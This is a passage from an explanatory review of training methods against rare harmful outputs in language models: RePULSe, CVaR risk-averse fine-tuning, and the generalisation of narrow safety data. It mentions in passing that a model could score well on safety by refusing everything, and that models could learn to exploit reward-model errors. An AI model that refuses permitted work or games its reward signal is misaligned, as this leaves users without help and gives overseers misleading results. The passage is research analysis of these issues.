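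They then trained SmolLM 135M and Llama 3.2 1B on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harmful answers. They counted an answer as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. Most answers below these thresholds were egregiously bad. RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the baselines did, to compensate for its extra sampling. On new prompts, it gave a better trade-off between average return and bad answers than the baselines, though with SmolLM only when bad answers were already rare. Once training with a drift penalty has converged, making bad answers even rarer must still lower the average return.

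RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated strings of text, but this test used only ten prompts.

The bad answers in these experiments were much more common than the "one-in-a-million failure mode" that the paper cites as motivation. Zhao and colleagues also measured the average return on the worst 0.01% of answers for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama. They chose these cut-offs to match their definitions of a bad answer, so bad answers probably occurred at roughly those rates. They tested each Llama run on 10,000 answers, which is too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate.

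The advantage also depends on training for long enough. With a weaker drift penalty, the models took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind baselines that had made twice as many updates. A safer starting model could be harder to improve, since it gives the proposal few bad answers to learn from. RePULSe searches only for bad answers to the prompts it is given, so it can miss a failure that only an unusual prompt would trigger.

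Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO may not generalise to failures that are missing or under-represented in its data. This is plausible, but they didn't include DPO in their comparisons. They also didn't test whether a developer could use the proposal's answers as the rejected answers in new DPO pairs, which would give pairs with rare failures the same starting weight of 0.5 as any other pair.

### Training on the worst fraction of outcomes

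Another approach is to maximise the average reward of only the worst answers. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR_α(R) = average of R over outcomes with R ≤ q_α

Here R is the reward and q_α is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Like the worst-group loss, CVaR focuses training on the worst results, but it selects individual answers by their reward, so nobody has to define groups.

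Suppose model A gives ten answers with rewards of −8, 2, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and model B gives ten answers with a reward of 4 each.

| Answers counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −8 | 4 |
| Worst 20% | −3 | 4 |
| Worst 50% | 2.2 | 4 |
| All | 5 | 4 |

Ordinary RLHF would favour model A, because its good answers make up for the terrible one. CVaR at any of the three smaller fractions would favour model B.

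A standard estimate of the CVaR gradient uses only the worst answers and multiplies each one's log-probability gradient by (R − q_α) / (α × number of answers in the batch). For model A with α = 0.2, the threshold is 2, so the answer with a reward of −8 gets a factor of −5 and the one at the threshold gets zero. With α = 0.1, the threshold is −8, so every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch, which is why a small α needs large batches.

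*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to complete film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. Training began with all the answers, so that the models could learn what a good one looked like, and gradually narrowed to the worst ones. The resulting models did better overall than models trained with ordinary RLHF, with the largest gains on the riskiest prompts.

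The sample answers show a weakness in the task. One prompt ended with "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This continuation contradicts the rest of the review, yet it scored 0.69, while the one from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several values of α. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained separate models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, and a single model that takes α as an input so that users can adjust α without retraining. The table shows results for Pythia 70M, a very small model. Safety is the negative of a harmfulness score, and sentiment is the probability that a film review is positive.

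| Answers used in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst tenth greatly improved safety on the worst answers and didn't reduce it on the broader average. For sentiment, it appeared to lower the broader average, but only by a small amount compared with the variation between runs. The safety score doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model could score well by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on reward models and used no human raters. A separate judge model slightly preferred the models trained for a single α to the adjustable one.

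The smallest α used in training was 0.1, and the worst tenth of answers is a thousand times as common as a 1-in-10,000 failure. A batch of 1,000 answers has 100 in its worst tenth, but nine times out of ten none of them will be that failure. Setting α to 0.0001 would mean discarding 9,999 of every 10,000 samples. CVaR is useful for bad answers that turn up in samples, but much rarer ones require something like RePULSe's proposal distribution.

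CVaR can also be used with DPO. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, but they try to control drift from the reference model, not rare harmful answers.

### Do reward models learn rare situations poorly?

RePULSe and CVaR training both depend on a reward model to give bad answers low scores. If the reward model gives a rare harmful answer a high score, RePULSe's proposal won't be trained to sample that answer, and CVaR training won't include it among the worst answers.

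Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests that this may be a systematic problem. Liu hypothesises that reward models develop specialised groups of neurons, or circuits, for rare situations, and that these circuits get too little training signal to score reliably. A language model trained against the reward model could then learn to exploit the errors. The paper's proposed bound on the error in rare situations includes a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of rare training examples. That term would be about ten times as large with 10 examples as with 990.

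The proposed remedy is to find neurons that respond more strongly to rare inputs, check how consistent they are, and generate extra training examples that activate the inconsistent ones. It also weights rare examples directly, but the weight starts near zero and never rises above one, so it delays their influence instead of amplifying it.

Liu reports no experiments and gives no proof of the bound, so the idea remains untested. Rare situations aren't always hard to learn. In the patient-message experiment with STaR-DRO, the rare codes started with a lower loss than the frequent ones. Researchers could test the idea directly by training several reward models on different numbers of pairs about one subject, then comparing their errors on new pairs about it.

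### When safety training covers cases it never saw

A missing comparison matters less if training on other comparisons also teaches the model the right behaviour. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* that this can happen even when the safety data is narrow. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B that had been trained only to be helpful, using 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples all came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. They excluded harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that also involved misinformation.

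Another model wrote the safety examples by revising harmful answers according to one of four sets of ethical principles, such as consequentialism or virtue ethics. With all four sets, both kinds of narrow training made the trained model safer on a general benchmark and on the category the researchers had filtered out. Del Pinal and colleagues think that fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned to imitate during pretraining, and that this character behaves consistently in new situations. In the earlier formula for how pairs affect one another, this would mean that the training examples have a positive dot product with many examples that nobody collected.

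The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that DPO generalises in the same way, and *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The paper tested DPO safety training on three models that handle both images and text, using situations where the danger lay in the consequences of a request rather than in harmful intent. The gains were smaller for more capable models, and the training made Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the three, slightly worse. In that model, punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities had changed most, so the training seems to have affected format more than judgement.

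Even when safety training generalises, it may only make a failure rarer. Angell and colleagues sampled five models that had all had safety training, and every one still gave harmful answers to some requests when asked often enough.
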